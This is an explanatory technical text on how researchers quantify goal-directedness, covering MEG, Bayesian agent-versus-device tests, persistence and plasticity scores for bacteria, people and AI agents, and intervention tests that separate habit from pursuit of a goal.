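Another theorem concerns intermediate steps. Suppose a mouse's moves affect whether it eats only through the square it ends up on. If the tester allows any utility function over the squares and any over eating, the score for the squares is at least as high as the score for eating, because giving each square the average utility of the meals it leads to predicts the same moves. A tester can therefore find evidence of pursuit without waiting for a distant result, but cannot tell from the score whether the mouse wants the square or the food. To find that out, the tester has to put the food on a different square.

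### Known and unknown goals in CliffWorld

In a longer task, an action's value depends on what comes later, so the tester has to work backward from the end to find the policies π_β. An algorithm then raises β if the system earns more utility than the current model policy and lowers it if the system earns less. Since the fit has a single peak, this procedure ends at the β that fits best.

If the tester does not know the utility function, MEG is the highest score that any function in a chosen class can achieve. For the mouse and the cheese, the class has only three members after rescaling: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or doesn't care. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues use a neural network as the utility function and train it to predict the behavior as well as possible. Training may not find the best function, so the result is only a lower bound on MEG.

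They tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff running along the top row between them. On 30 percent of moves, wind pushes it one extra square up. It earns 10 points in the goal square, and loses 10 on a cliff square and 1 anywhere else. In one experiment, they took an optimal policy and replaced a share of its moves with random ones.

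| Share of random moves | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

In the other experiment the policies were optimal, and the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

| Goal squares | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
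| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues explain that success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal, since more policies succeed at it. The scores for the known utility mostly fall as the task gets easier, though the last one rises slightly. The scores for an unknown utility stay high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true one does. With a single goal square, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known one. The true reward is itself a function of the squares, so the search evidently missed the best function.

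The score falls surprisingly steeply, from 37.8 for an optimal policy to 2.4 for one with 10 percent random moves. A likely reason is that MEG assumes mistakes with larger losses are rarer than those with smaller losses, while these policies move at random just as often beside the cliff as elsewhere. Suppose a system faces one choice where the better option is worth 1 point more and another where it is worth 10 points more, and it chooses correctly 90 percent of the time in both. Fitting β separately to each choice would give a total score of 0.74 nats. With a single β, which the definition requires, the total is 0.46. A low score can therefore mean that the system's mistakes don't follow the pattern MEG assumes, even though the system is clearly pursuing the goal.

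In the first table, at 10 percent random moves, a utility function fitted to the behavior predicts it far better than the actual reward does (26.1 nats against 2.4). This gap also calls for care, because fitting the function afterward brings back some of the freedom that made Shah's function empty. Restricting the function to squares limits that freedom but doesn't remove it. A sensible precaution is to fit the function on one set of grids and compute the score on another.

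MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The tester must be able to run alternative policies in the environment, so recordings of behavior are not enough, and the computation may be infeasible for large problems. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different places. The score also depends heavily on the choice of variables. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would be pointless. If the tester doesn't record the variable the system is actually pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

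### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal with random choice, but the more serious alternative explanation is usually a simple rule, such as the one that guides the *Portia* spider. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goals with rules directly. It calls a system a device if it is best described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if it is best described as pursuing a goal. Its examples come from Dennett. A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room at 20 °C" are about equally simple.

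Their method uses Bayes' rule. The observer starts with even odds, works out how probable the observed actions are if the system is a device and if it is an agent, and updates:

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) ÷ [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)].

Each of the two probabilities is an average over many possibilities. In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. If the triangle is a device, it reacts only to what is on the square in front of it and to its own last move, which gives 24 situations and about 10^14 possible sets of reactions. If it is an agent, it wants one of the balloons and takes the best step toward it, except for an unknown proportion of errors.

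Suppose the triangle has just moved right and takes ten more steps right through empty squares to a balloon, with the other three balloons behind it. Each step is the only best one available. Under Orseau and colleagues' formulas, the probability of these steps is about 1/44 for an agent and 1/286 for a device. The odds favor an agent by only 6.5 to 1 because "keep going" explains the path nearly as well as "get to the balloon" does.

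Now suppose that after five of the ten steps the triangle turns into a side passage toward the balloon, although the square ahead is still empty. The probability that the agent would move this way is still 1/44, but the probability for the device falls to 1/17,640 because nothing in front of the triangle accounts for the turn. This makes the odds 400 to 1 in favor of the agent.

Orseau and colleagues ran longer paths and reported how surprising each was under either description, in nats. The lower number marks the better explanation.

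| Path | Device | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Going in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heading for one balloon, then switching to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The inefficient path still counts as an agent's, because local reactions don't easily explain even a poor route to a hard-to-reach balloon. The result for the path that changes direction depends on whether the observer allows the goal to change along the way. If so, the agent description predicts the path much better than the device description. If the observer assumes a single goal, its surprise under the agent description rises to 92.1, and the device description predicts the path better.

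For the random path, the method gives a 92 percent probability that the triangle is a device. Yet someone who simply treated the four directions as equally likely would have had a surprise of 138.6, lower than either description. Even odds between agent and device leave no room for a system that is neither, so it would be wise to include pure chance as a separate hypothesis. (Scores for how directly a system moves toward a goal need a similar correction for chance.)

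The method can also classify a lookup table as an agent. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well by reacting to the position, without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. By the same reasoning, the method would classify a system that faithfully copies a goal-seeking demonstrator as an agent, so it detects a goal in the behavior without showing how the system produces that behavior.

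The answer also depends on which rules the observer considers. If the devices in the grid could react to their exact position, one of them could store the whole route to the balloon, and the turn into the side passage would be easier to explain. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the resulting probability as subjective. The 2024 measures are based on their approach. MacDermott and colleagues extended it to other kinds of decision problem and replaced its model of errors, which ignored how serious an error was.

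### Measuring without a particular goal

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that would work in more complex settings than small grids. They do not name a goal at all. They ask how much more likely a policy would be if someone had drawn a goal at random and solved for the best behavior than if someone had drawn the policy itself at random:

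G(π) = P(π | random goal, then a near-optimal policy) ÷ P(π | random policy).

For example, suppose a system can be in room A or room B, and in each room it can stay or move to the other. There are four policies, each with probability 1/4 if drawn at random. Each room has a random reward, which the system receives for every step that ends there. If A's reward is higher, the best policy is to stay in A and leave B, and if B's is higher, the best policy is the reverse. Each of those two policies has probability 1/2 under a random goal, so its G is 2. The policies "always stay" and "always move" are best only if the two rewards are equal, so their G is 0.

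With more rooms, there are too many policies and rewards to list, so Xu and Rivera generate policies of both kinds and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability *p* that a policy came from a random goal, then G = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.8 means G = 4. They also propose a version in which only a few states carry reward. They argue that a sparse goal is simpler and favors policies that look further ahead.

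In tests on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions, the classifier's most useful clue was whether a policy stays where it is, followed by how many other states it can reach. Goal-derived policies stay in place less often and keep more options open, which fits earlier theoretical work on optimal behavior.

For language models, they fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on math problems, computing the training error on every token (a word or piece of a word) in some runs and on one or ten random tokens in others. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds of training apart using the models' internal activity. On models trained on a different set of math problems, it ranked the one-token models as most sparse, then the ten-token models, then the every-token models.

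That last experiment shows that sparse training has a detectable effect, but not that the effect is related to goals. A model that learns from one random token per answer is still learning to predict text, and its training doesn't encourage planning ahead any more than training on every token does. Rajcic and Søgaard also question equating sparsity with goal-directedness.

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, an article in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, propose to grade goal-directedness by how far ahead a system's model of the world reaches. They work within the free energy principle, a theory on which self-organizing systems act so as to keep surprise low. Every such system reduces a quantity called free energy,

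F = −log P(*o*) + KL(*Q* ‖ *P*),

where the first term is how surprising its observations *o* are, and the second is the gap between its beliefs *Q* about the hidden causes of those observations and the correct beliefs *P*. Some systems also work out how much free energy they should expect if they did one thing or another. Beni and Friston reserve the advanced, agentic kind of goal-directedness for these.

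A cup of tea cools until it reaches room temperature, and its next state depends only on its present one. Someone who adds cold milk to avoid scalding her tongue is acting on a forecast of what the milk will do. Natural selection is like the cooling tea, since it acts on the organisms that exist now and does not compare possible futures. This distinction also puts the ball in the bowl at the bottom of the scale, where most people would want it.

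Beni and Friston call their proposal a measure but give no procedure for calculating it. A tester could let a system choose between a small reward now and a larger one after some number of steps, and record the longest delay at which it still chooses the larger. But a system might score low because it cares less about later rewards, even if it foresees the larger one. A system that imitates a patient demonstrator would score high without making any forecast of its own.

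### Can the score be objective?

Several of Rajcic and Søgaard's reasons for doubting that such scores are objective are variations on the mouse example. In one, there is no cheese, so every route is equally good and a mouse that searches hard for cheese is indistinguishable from one that wanders. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so again no route is better than any other.

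MEG gives zero in the first case because the mouse cannot affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this but argue that zero is also the highest score available there, so all behavior is equally goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues read the zero as a lack of evidence, which is a better interpretation. The mouse may well be looking for cheese, as a cat may be waiting at an empty mousehole, and the tester can find out by supplying cheese on some trials.

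The black hole is a better objection. The score is zero if the tester records only whether the mouse falls in, but it can be positive if the tester also records how long the mouse takes to fall in, because one direction may be quicker than the other. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on how the tester describes the situation, but that description is part of the goal hypothesis, and a careful tester states it in advance.

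The mouse also illustrates their point about how finely to specify a goal. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. If every trial uses cheddar, then "cheddar" and "cheese" both score 0.37 for a mouse that turns toward it 90 percent of the time. A trial with mozzarella separates the two hypotheses. If the mouse turns toward the mozzarella 90 percent of the time, the cheese hypothesis scores 0.37 again, while the cheddar hypothesis scores zero because it doesn't favor either direction. Someone can always propose a finer distinction, such as cheese on weekdays, so no series of trials can settle the goal completely. But a trial can still distinguish between two hypotheses that predict different behavior in it.

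Other agents make the problem harder. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice racing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to decide whether its rival has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing, and the rival may be making similar guesses. Modeling these guesses quickly becomes intractable, which makes it difficult in practice to score AI agents that deal with people or with one another.

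Rajcic and Søgaard also conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, since neither their linear nor their nonlinear classifiers could identify a network's task from its raw weights. This does little to undermine behavioral tests, because the two tasks used different data, and running each network on fresh examples of both should show which task it had learned.

A further complication is that a system may have a goal it can't achieve. Rajcic and Søgaard point to later work by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025), who estimate what a language model can do and then compare its behavior with the best it could do.

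Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to accept such measures as useful heuristics, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable. That is enough for most testing, because researchers who use the same stated goal, list of variables and chance baseline will get the same score, and the score leads to predictions that can turn out wrong.

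Suppose a tester fits β = ln 3 to the mouse's first fifty trials. In the next hundred, the mouse should turn toward the cheese about 90 times, give or take 3, whereas a wandering mouse would do so about 50 times, give or take 5. The hypothesis also yields a riskier prediction. If the tester doubles the stakes, to utilities of ±2, the same β implies that the mouse will turn toward the cheese about 99 percent of the time, whereas a mouse that does so out of habit would stay at about 90 percent.

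## Measuring persistence and plasticity

To compute MEG, a tester has to know what would have happened if the system had chosen differently. Lee and McShea propose separate scores for persistence and plasticity, which a tester can calculate from only a record of where the system went, the position of the goal, and an estimate of how random movement would do in the same place. They designed the scores for stationary, external goals that attract the system.

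### Persistence

The persistence score measures how much more often a system moves toward its goal than it would by chance. The tester takes these steps:

1. State the goal and mark its position.
2. Divide the space into bands in which conditions are roughly uniform, such as rings at different distances from the goal.
3. For one band, count the moves that start there (N) and the "good" moves among them, which end closer to the goal (G).
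4. Find the chance baseline (R), the probability that a system moving at random in that band would make a good move.
5. Calculate

P = (G/N − R) ÷ (1 − R).

The top of the fraction is the margin by which the system beats chance, and the bottom is the largest margin possible. P is therefore 1 if every move is good and 0 if the system does no better than chance. On an open line, where R is 0.5, a system that makes 75 good moves in 100 scores 0.5.

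This procedure does not require the tester to disturb the system. Lee and McShea reason that a disturbance only moves the system to a new point, and the tester can check whether it heads for the goal from there. This lets researchers score old recordings, but a system that has never been disturbed can also get a P of 1. A tester who wants to measure persistence in the original sense should count only the moves that follow a disturbance.

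R varies by location because boundaries and movement rules limit what a random mover can do. On a square grid, a system away from the edges and diagonal to the goal has two good moves out of four, so R is 0.5. If it is directly in line with the goal, only one of the four is good and R is 0.25. At an edge it has three moves, and R is 0.33 or 0.67 depending on where the goal lies. In some corners both available moves are good, so R is 1 and P is undefined. Ignoring an edge can make a random mover appear persistent. Where two of the three moves at an edge are good, a random mover will make good moves 67 percent of the time, and a tester who used 0.5 as the baseline would give it a P of 0.33 instead of 0.

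Bands are also necessary because a system may detect its goal in some places and not in others. Lee and McShea imagine a blindfolded person who is looking for a pizza in a large field and can smell it only within 10 meters. Suppose the person makes 100 moves inside that range, 80 of them good, and 300 moves outside it, 150 of them good. With R at 0.5, P is 0.6 inside and 0 outside. Pooling all 400 moves gives a P of 0.15, which is wrong for both places.

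### Plasticity

Nagel and Sommerhoff wanted to know whether a system can reach its goal from a range of conditions. Lee and McShea point out that on an unbounded line or plane even a random walk reaches the goal eventually, so they measure how much longer the path gets as the starting point moves farther away. The tester groups the runs by starting distance, finds the median path length in each group, and fits a straight line to the medians. If the slope of the line is S, plasticity is

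Q = 1/S.

A system that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1 and a Q of 1. If runs that start 2, 4 and 6 steps away have median lengths of 3, 6 and 9 steps, the slope is 1.5 and Q is 0.67. Medians work better than means here because a path can be far longer than the starting distance but never shorter, so a few very long runs would distort a mean.

Lee and McShea require the fitted line to pass through zero. Suppose a system always wastes 10 steps at the start and then goes straight to the goal, so that runs from 5, 10 and 15 steps away take 15, 20 and 25 steps. A line through zero has a slope of about 1.86, which makes Q 0.54. A line that need not pass through zero has a slope of 1, which makes Q 1. Only the line through zero counts the fixed delay against the system, so a tester should choose between the two fits in advance.

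Q has no correction for chance, because the lengths of random walks vary too much to provide a stable baseline. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a related score that does include one:

K = log₁₀(average cost of a random search ÷ average cost of the system's search).

In a corridor 10 steps long, a random walker that starts at the closed end needs 100 steps on average to reach the open end. A system that takes 10 steps is ten times as efficient, which gives it a K of 1. The comparison works because the closed end keeps the random walker's average finite. Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K is only as reliable as its baseline, and that the random walker must face the same constraints and costs as the system. Both points also apply to R.

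### Bacteria in a chemical gradient

Lee and McShea first applied their scores to recordings of *Escherichia coli* in a narrow channel. The channel connected a reservoir of a chemical that attracts the bacteria to a reservoir without it, so the concentration rose steadily from one end to the other. *E. coli* swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that turn it in a random new direction. Its runs last longer when the concentration around it is rising, so it gradually moves toward the source.

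The researchers used only position along the channel, on a scale from 0 at the high-concentration end to 1,022 at the other. They discarded tracks shorter than 2 seconds and checked the position of each remaining bacterium every half second. A move was good if it ended at a higher concentration. They divided the channel into ten bands of 100 units and one of 22, and set R at 0.5 because nothing blocked movement in either direction.

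In the band from 500 to 600, 13,748 of 26,303 moves were good. That is 52.3 percent, which gives a P of 0.045, and P was about 0.04 in most of the other bands. Nobody could detect so slight a bias in a few dozen moves, but with 26,000 the standard error of P is only about 0.006. (The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because several half-second moves can belong to the same run.)

The bands at the two ends gave odd results, −0.008 where the concentration was highest and 0.157 where it was lowest, probably because of the filter. Bacteria that swam out of the camera's view left short tracks, and discarding these removed good moves at the highest concentration and bad moves at the lowest.

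To measure plasticity, the researchers had to choose a goal line, since the bacteria had no object to stop at. With the line at 300, the slope was 1.401 and Q was 0.714. With the line at 100, the slope was 1.994 and Q was 0.502. Lee and McShea conclude that plasticity varies with the concentration. This may be true, but a tester can also get a higher score by moving an arbitrary line, so the goal hypothesis should specify the line's position.

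### A person looking for a hidden heat source

In the second demonstration, the researchers drew a 17-by-9 grid on a metal plate and hid a heat source beneath it. A person started at the center and moved one finger along the grid lines, about 2.5 centimeters at a time, until it reached the source. They repeated this 40 times with the source in different places. On average, the person first felt the heat from 3.9 grid units away.

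Each band was a ring one unit wide, and R was the average chance baseline for the moves in that ring.

| Distance from source | Good moves | All moves | R | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 89 | 136 | 0.379 | 0.443 |
| 3–4 | 85 | 120 | 0.442 | 0.478 |
| 5–6 | 72 | 132 | 0.466 | 0.149 |
| 8–9 | 19 | 38 | 0.452 | 0.088 |
| 11–12 | 13 | 21 | 0.484 | 0.262 |
| 13–14 | 4 | 10 | 0.517 | −0.241 |
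| 15–16 | 6 | 7 | 0.500 | 0.714 |

For the ring from 3 to 4 units, G/N is 85/120, or 0.708, so

P = (0.708 − 0.442) ÷ (1 − 0.442) = 0.478.

Out to 12 units, P ranged from 0.088 to 0.478 (Lee and McShea round these down to 0.08 and 0.47). The scores beyond that distance mean little. The score of −0.241 is based on only 10 moves, so its standard error is about 0.3, compared with 0.07 for the score of 0.478.

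P was mostly above zero even where the person could not feel the heat. This seems to be because the person could see the grid, avoided its edges and tried to cover new ground, which brought the finger closer to the source more often than random movement would. The baseline R was therefore too low. The tester could get a better baseline by having the same person search a cold plate and counting how often the moves approached a spot chosen in secret.

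The slope for plasticity was 5.673, so Q was 0.176. Q was low partly because the researchers measured starting distance in a straight line but path length in steps along the grid. A source 3 units across and 4 up was 5 units away but took at least 7 steps to reach, so even a perfect searcher would get a Q of only 0.71 if every source lay in that direction.

### What the two results show together

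The bacteria's Q at the first goal line was four times the person's, but this does not mean that bacteria are more goal-directed. The bacteria were in the gradient from the start, while the person often had to search the plate before feeling any heat, which lengthened the measured path. The person also had to find a point, whereas the bacteria only had to cross a line. Each of the person's runs continued until it succeeded, but a bacterium counted only if it crossed the line while the camera was following it. Lee and McShea reject the comparison. A fair one would need setups that are alike in the ways that matter to each species. Immersing a person in the bacteria's chemical would not achieve this, because the person would be more concerned about drowning.

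They do draw another conclusion from the two demonstrations. The bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity, and the person had the reverse, so the two properties seem to be partly independent. The differences between the setups weaken this evidence too. Their thought experiment about two people with the same goal is more convincing, and it is easy to put numbers to it:

- One person takes 100 steps of 1 meter in a fine zigzag. Ninety of the steps bring the goal 10 centimeters closer and ten take it 10 centimeters farther away. With R at 0.5, P is 0.8. But the person has walked 100 meters to get 8 meters closer, so if other runs are similar, Q is only 0.08.
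- The other takes 90 steps of 1 centimeter, half of them toward the goal and half away, and 10 steps of 1 meter straight toward it. Only 55 of the 100 steps are good, so P is 0.1. But the person has walked 10.9 meters to get 10 meters closer, and Q is 0.92.

P and Q are not independent if every move is the same size, all movement is along a line, and the system's tendency is the same everywhere. A walker with a P of 0.04 gets closer by an average of 0.04 step lengths per step, so it needs about 25 steps for each step length of starting distance. Its Q, calculated from mean path lengths, is therefore also 0.04. A gap between the scores can result from a feature of the system, such as uneven moves or a tendency that changes from place to place. It can also result from how the tester selected the runs, which probably explains much of the gap for the bacteria.

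One system may be more persistent than another but less plastic, and there may then be no answer to which is more goal-directed overall. A tester should therefore report both scores instead of averaging them.

### Scoring an AI agent's steps

Lee and McShea suggest applying the scores to anything whose state can get closer to a target, such as the temperature of a house, and not only to movement through physical space. For an AI agent, the distance to the goal can be the smallest number of actions still needed to finish its task. A good move is then an action that reduces this number, and R is the share of available actions that would reduce it.

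Suppose an agent is filling in an expense claim, and at each point it has ten possible actions, two of which would bring the claim closer to completion. R is 0.2. If 60 of the agent's 100 actions shorten the task, then

P = (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

On a simpler form where six of the ten actions helped, the same 60 good moves would give a P of 0, because clicking at random would do as well.

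Arghal and colleagues' grid experiments come close to supplying these numbers for a language model. In mazes without loops, 66.6 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's moves were on the shortest route. One of the four directions is right at each square of such a maze, so R is 0.25 and P is about 0.55. (P is approximate because the researchers averaged the percentage over runs and stopped each run at 1.5 times the length of the shortest route.) The model was free to walk into walls, so a random mover should be too, which makes 0.25 the better baseline. Excluding moves into walls would leave two open directions at most points in a corridor, raising R to 0.5 and cutting P to 0.33.

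Most tasks have no map for measuring the remaining distance to the goal, but people can still judge whether a step helped. For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs of AI agents that used tools such as web search. They gave a step +1 if it advanced the task, 0 if it was neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. Two experts labeled each run independently and agreed on 89.1 percent of steps. The share of steps labeled +1 can serve as G/N, but a single error can count against the score several times, because the experts also marked every step that depended on a mistake as −1 until the agent corrected it or moved on to an unrelated part of the task.

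R cannot be calculated from these labels. An agent that can type any command has practically unlimited actions, nearly all of them useless, which puts R near zero and makes P almost equal to G/N. That baseline is too easy to beat, because any competent language model types sensible commands whatever its goal is. A stricter baseline would come from running the same agent in the same environment without telling it the task, and counting how often its actions happened to advance the task.

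Software can sometimes measure progress without human judges. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) studied agents that handle requests from simulated customers. It replayed each conversation up to a given point in a fresh copy of the environment and checked what had changed, without relying on the agent's own report. This method cannot distinguish an agent that is still gathering information from one that is ready to act, since neither has changed anything yet, so necessary questions to the customer would look like wasted moves.

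To measure plasticity, a tester needs the length of the shortest solution to each task, which serves as the starting distance. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, worked out minimal sequences of human actions for 369 computer tasks, with average lengths ranging from about 3 actions for image editing to 13 for spreadsheets. They report that leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. They calculated this ratio by dividing an agent's success rate, 41.4 percent, by an efficiency score (15.6 percent for the lower figure) that also penalizes steps spent on failed tasks, so the ratio is not the slope S. If failed runs used half of the allowed steps on average, the penalty alone would produce a factor of 2, and successful runs would be only about a third longer than necessary.

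*UI-CUBE* (2025) gives step counts for short and long tasks, which allow a rough estimate of Q. People needed an average of 5.6 steps for simple tasks and 41.4 for complex ones. OpenAI's computer-use model of the time took 1.9 times as many steps as people on simple tasks and 1.2 times as many on complex ones, while Anthropic's took 3.3 and 2.1 times as many. Fitting a line through zero to each model's counts gives a Q of about 0.82 for OpenAI's model and 0.47 for Anthropic's. But both models completed only about a tenth of the complex tasks, so if the counts leave out failed runs, these scores describe a small and probably unusual sample.

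### How the scores go wrong

Discarding failed runs can make even a system with no goal look plastic. Imagine a walker that tosses a coin before every step and starts 2, 4 or 6 steps from the goal. The tester stops each run after 10 steps and keeps only those that have arrived, which are about 55, 23 and 7 percent of the runs from the three distances. Their median lengths are 4, 6 and 8 steps, because from far away only the most direct walks arrive in time. A line through zero fitted to these medians has a slope of 1.43, so Q is 0.70, almost the same as the bacteria's 0.714. Lee and McShea acknowledge that their bacterial data favor short tracks but see no reason to expect a systematic bias in the slope, though the coin-tossing walker provides one. A success rate that falls as the starting distance grows is a warning sign, so a tester should report that rate alongside Q.

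The same selection biases measures of persistence. On GAIA, a set of questions that agents answer by searching the web and reading files, Fan and colleagues' experts judged that 80.9 percent of steps in successful runs advanced the task, but only 27.1 percent in failed ones. Weighted by number of steps, the figure for all runs is about 38 percent. Including every run only partly solves the problem, because an agent can also keep its score from falling by giving up. The weakest model in the study had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of good steps, since it tended to stop early on hard tasks, before it could make more mistakes.

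If the tester assumes the wrong goal, P will usually be low, and the bad moves may lead toward something else. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some of their grids. GPT-OSS-20B picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its moves off the shortest route were toward the key. A tester who saw this could calculate P again with the key as the goal, but would need new runs to confirm the result. Two goals in the same place always get the same scores, so these measures cannot answer Rajcic and Søgaard's question of how finely to specify a goal.

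Repulsion makes P negative. A rabbit running from a fox might make 30 moves toward the fox in 100, which gives a P of −0.4 if R is 0.5. Lee and McShea treat negative scores as chance results, which is reasonable when the goal attracts the system and there are few moves, but the rabbit's score is more than four standard errors below zero. The size of a negative score is hard to interpret because the lowest possible score depends on R. A system that never approaches the object scores −1 if R is 0.5 but only −0.25 if R is 0.2. To measure avoidance properly, the tester should count moves away from the object as good and recalculate R. Q has no meaning here because the rabbit is not trying to arrive anywhere.

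Both scores also rest on the assumption that the system stays the same throughout a trial. An animal may eat its fill halfway through, and an AI agent may lose track of its instructions as the record of its work gets longer. With R at 0.5, a system that makes 80 good moves in its first 100 and 50 in its next 100 has an overall P of 0.3, even though its P fell from 0.6 to 0. Plotting P against time would show the drop. Lee and McShea suggest that the steadiness of persistence over time, which they call "stick-to-it-iveness," might be a further component of goal-directedness.

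A ball in a bowl of honey gets perfect scores. It creeps straight to the bottom from wherever the tester releases it, so P and Q are both 1. Without friction, it would swing back and forth forever, spending equal time moving toward the bottom and away from it, and P would be 0. P therefore mostly measures friction in the ball's case. Lee and McShea do not regard this as a failure, because they offer the scores for comparing systems that people already agree are goal-directed.

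A tester can exclude the ball by taking R from the movements of an inert substitute. R is then 1 in the bowl of honey, so P is undefined. In the bacteria's channel R stays at 0.5, so the bacteria keep their small positive score. This correction doesn't help with a system that copies a goal-seeking demonstrator, because the imitator would get the same scores as the demonstrator in familiar situations.

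Despite its name, the plasticity score measures only how direct the paths are. An agent that always takes the shortest route has a Q of 1 whether it knows one route or twenty. Using a variety of routes can even lower the score. Suppose two agents can each download a file in 4 steps when the download button works, but the button fails in most runs. When it fails, one agent finds the file on another site, which takes 12 steps in all, and the other gives up. The long runs raise the first agent's median path length and so reduce its Q. The second agent's Q stays the same because the calculation excludes failed runs.

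## Blocking the route, moving the goal and changing its value

The agent that found its file on another site showed variety of means, which is reaching the same goal by a different kind of action when the usual one fails. The plasticity score does not capture this, so a tester has to block the usual action on purpose. Moving the goal, or making it worthless, helps show which state the behavior tracks.

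Suppose an AI agent fetches a report every morning by clicking a download button. It may do this to get the report, or out of habit, meaning the situation triggers the action regardless of what the action achieves. Five changes help to distinguish these two explanations.

| Change | Control | Expected of a habit | Expected of a goal-directed agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block the route: disable the download button | Disable a button the agent never uses | Keeps clicking, or gives up | Gets the report another way |
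| Remove an obstacle: restore a broken page that the agent has been working around | Restore a page that was never on its way | Keeps taking the detour | Goes straight to the report |
| Move the goal: put the report in a new folder and another file in its place | Replace the report with a fresh copy in the old folder | Fetches whatever is in the old folder | Fetches the report from the new one |
| Change the value: tell the agent that nobody needs the report | Tell it that nobody needs some other file | Fetches the report anyway | Leaves it |
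| Break the link: have the report arrive by itself | Have another file arrive by itself | Keeps fetching | Stops fetching |

Each control is a change about as large as the test change, but one that should make no difference to an agent pursuing the report. Without the control, a tester could mistake a reaction to anything unusual for a response to the test change.

### Blocking the usual route

In 1890, the psychologist William James took the ability to pursue a fixed end by varying means as the mark of a mind. He illustrated this by comparing Romeo with iron filings. Filings fly toward a magnet, but if someone covers the magnet with a card, they press against the card and never go around it. Romeo moves toward Juliet just as directly when nothing is in the way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way past.

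He also described a harder case, a headless frog that wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot. After an experimenter amputates that foot, the stump moves uselessly for a while, and then the left foot often wipes the acid away. Some nineteenth-century physiologists concluded that the spinal cord acts for a purpose, but a short series of reflexes, each starting only if the irritation continues after the previous one, would produce the same switch.

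A tester can tell a list from a choice by recording what the system tries first. Suppose the agent has five other ways to get the report, only one works today, and the agent can see which. An agent that goes through the five in an arbitrary order will pick the right one first 20 percent of the time, and it will always find it within five tries. If another agent picks it first in 84 percent of runs, its score on the chance-corrected scale that Lee and McShea use for persistence is

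(0.84 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.8.

The first agent scores 0. Had the tester counted only eventual successes, both would have looked perfect.

### Cells, tissues and sorting arrays

In *Bioelectric networks*, Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, applies James's criterion to cells and tissues. He says that anyone who attributes a goal to such a system must specify the space of states it moves through, the states that count as the goal, and how well it should reach them after a disturbance.

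One of his examples fits the criterion badly. A drug that temporarily blocks the electrical connections between cells can make flatworm fragments grow the heads of other species with no genetic change, which suggests that genes alone do not determine which head grows. But the fragments reach a different outcome, rather than their usual one by new means.

When experimenters scramble a tadpole's facial features, the features move to their correct positions as the animal turns into a frog, as described in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024). An eye that starts too far forward has to move differently from one that starts too far back, so a fixed set of movements could not correct both.

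But the ability has limits. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, deformed the faces of tadpoles with either thioridazine or ivermectin and compared them with untreated animals at two stages of growth. At the first stage, both drugs had distorted one facial cartilage to a similar degree. By the second, the cartilage's angle no longer differed significantly from normal in the thioridazine group, but it had become worse in the ivermectin group. A lower-jaw cartilage got worse in every tadpole exposed to ivermectin.

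"No longer significantly different" is a weak standard for a correction, since a small sample can produce that result without one, and the lower jaws of the thioridazine group still differed from normal. Even so, ivermectin is a counterexample to an earlier model in which any facial defect short of a missing structure could set off the repair. Tadpoles exposed to ivermectin may lack the goal, or they may lack only the ability to reach it, because the drug may have damaged whatever carries out the repair. A tester could expose tadpoles to both drugs. If the defects that thioridazine causes then also failed to heal, ivermectin would probably be disabling the repair.

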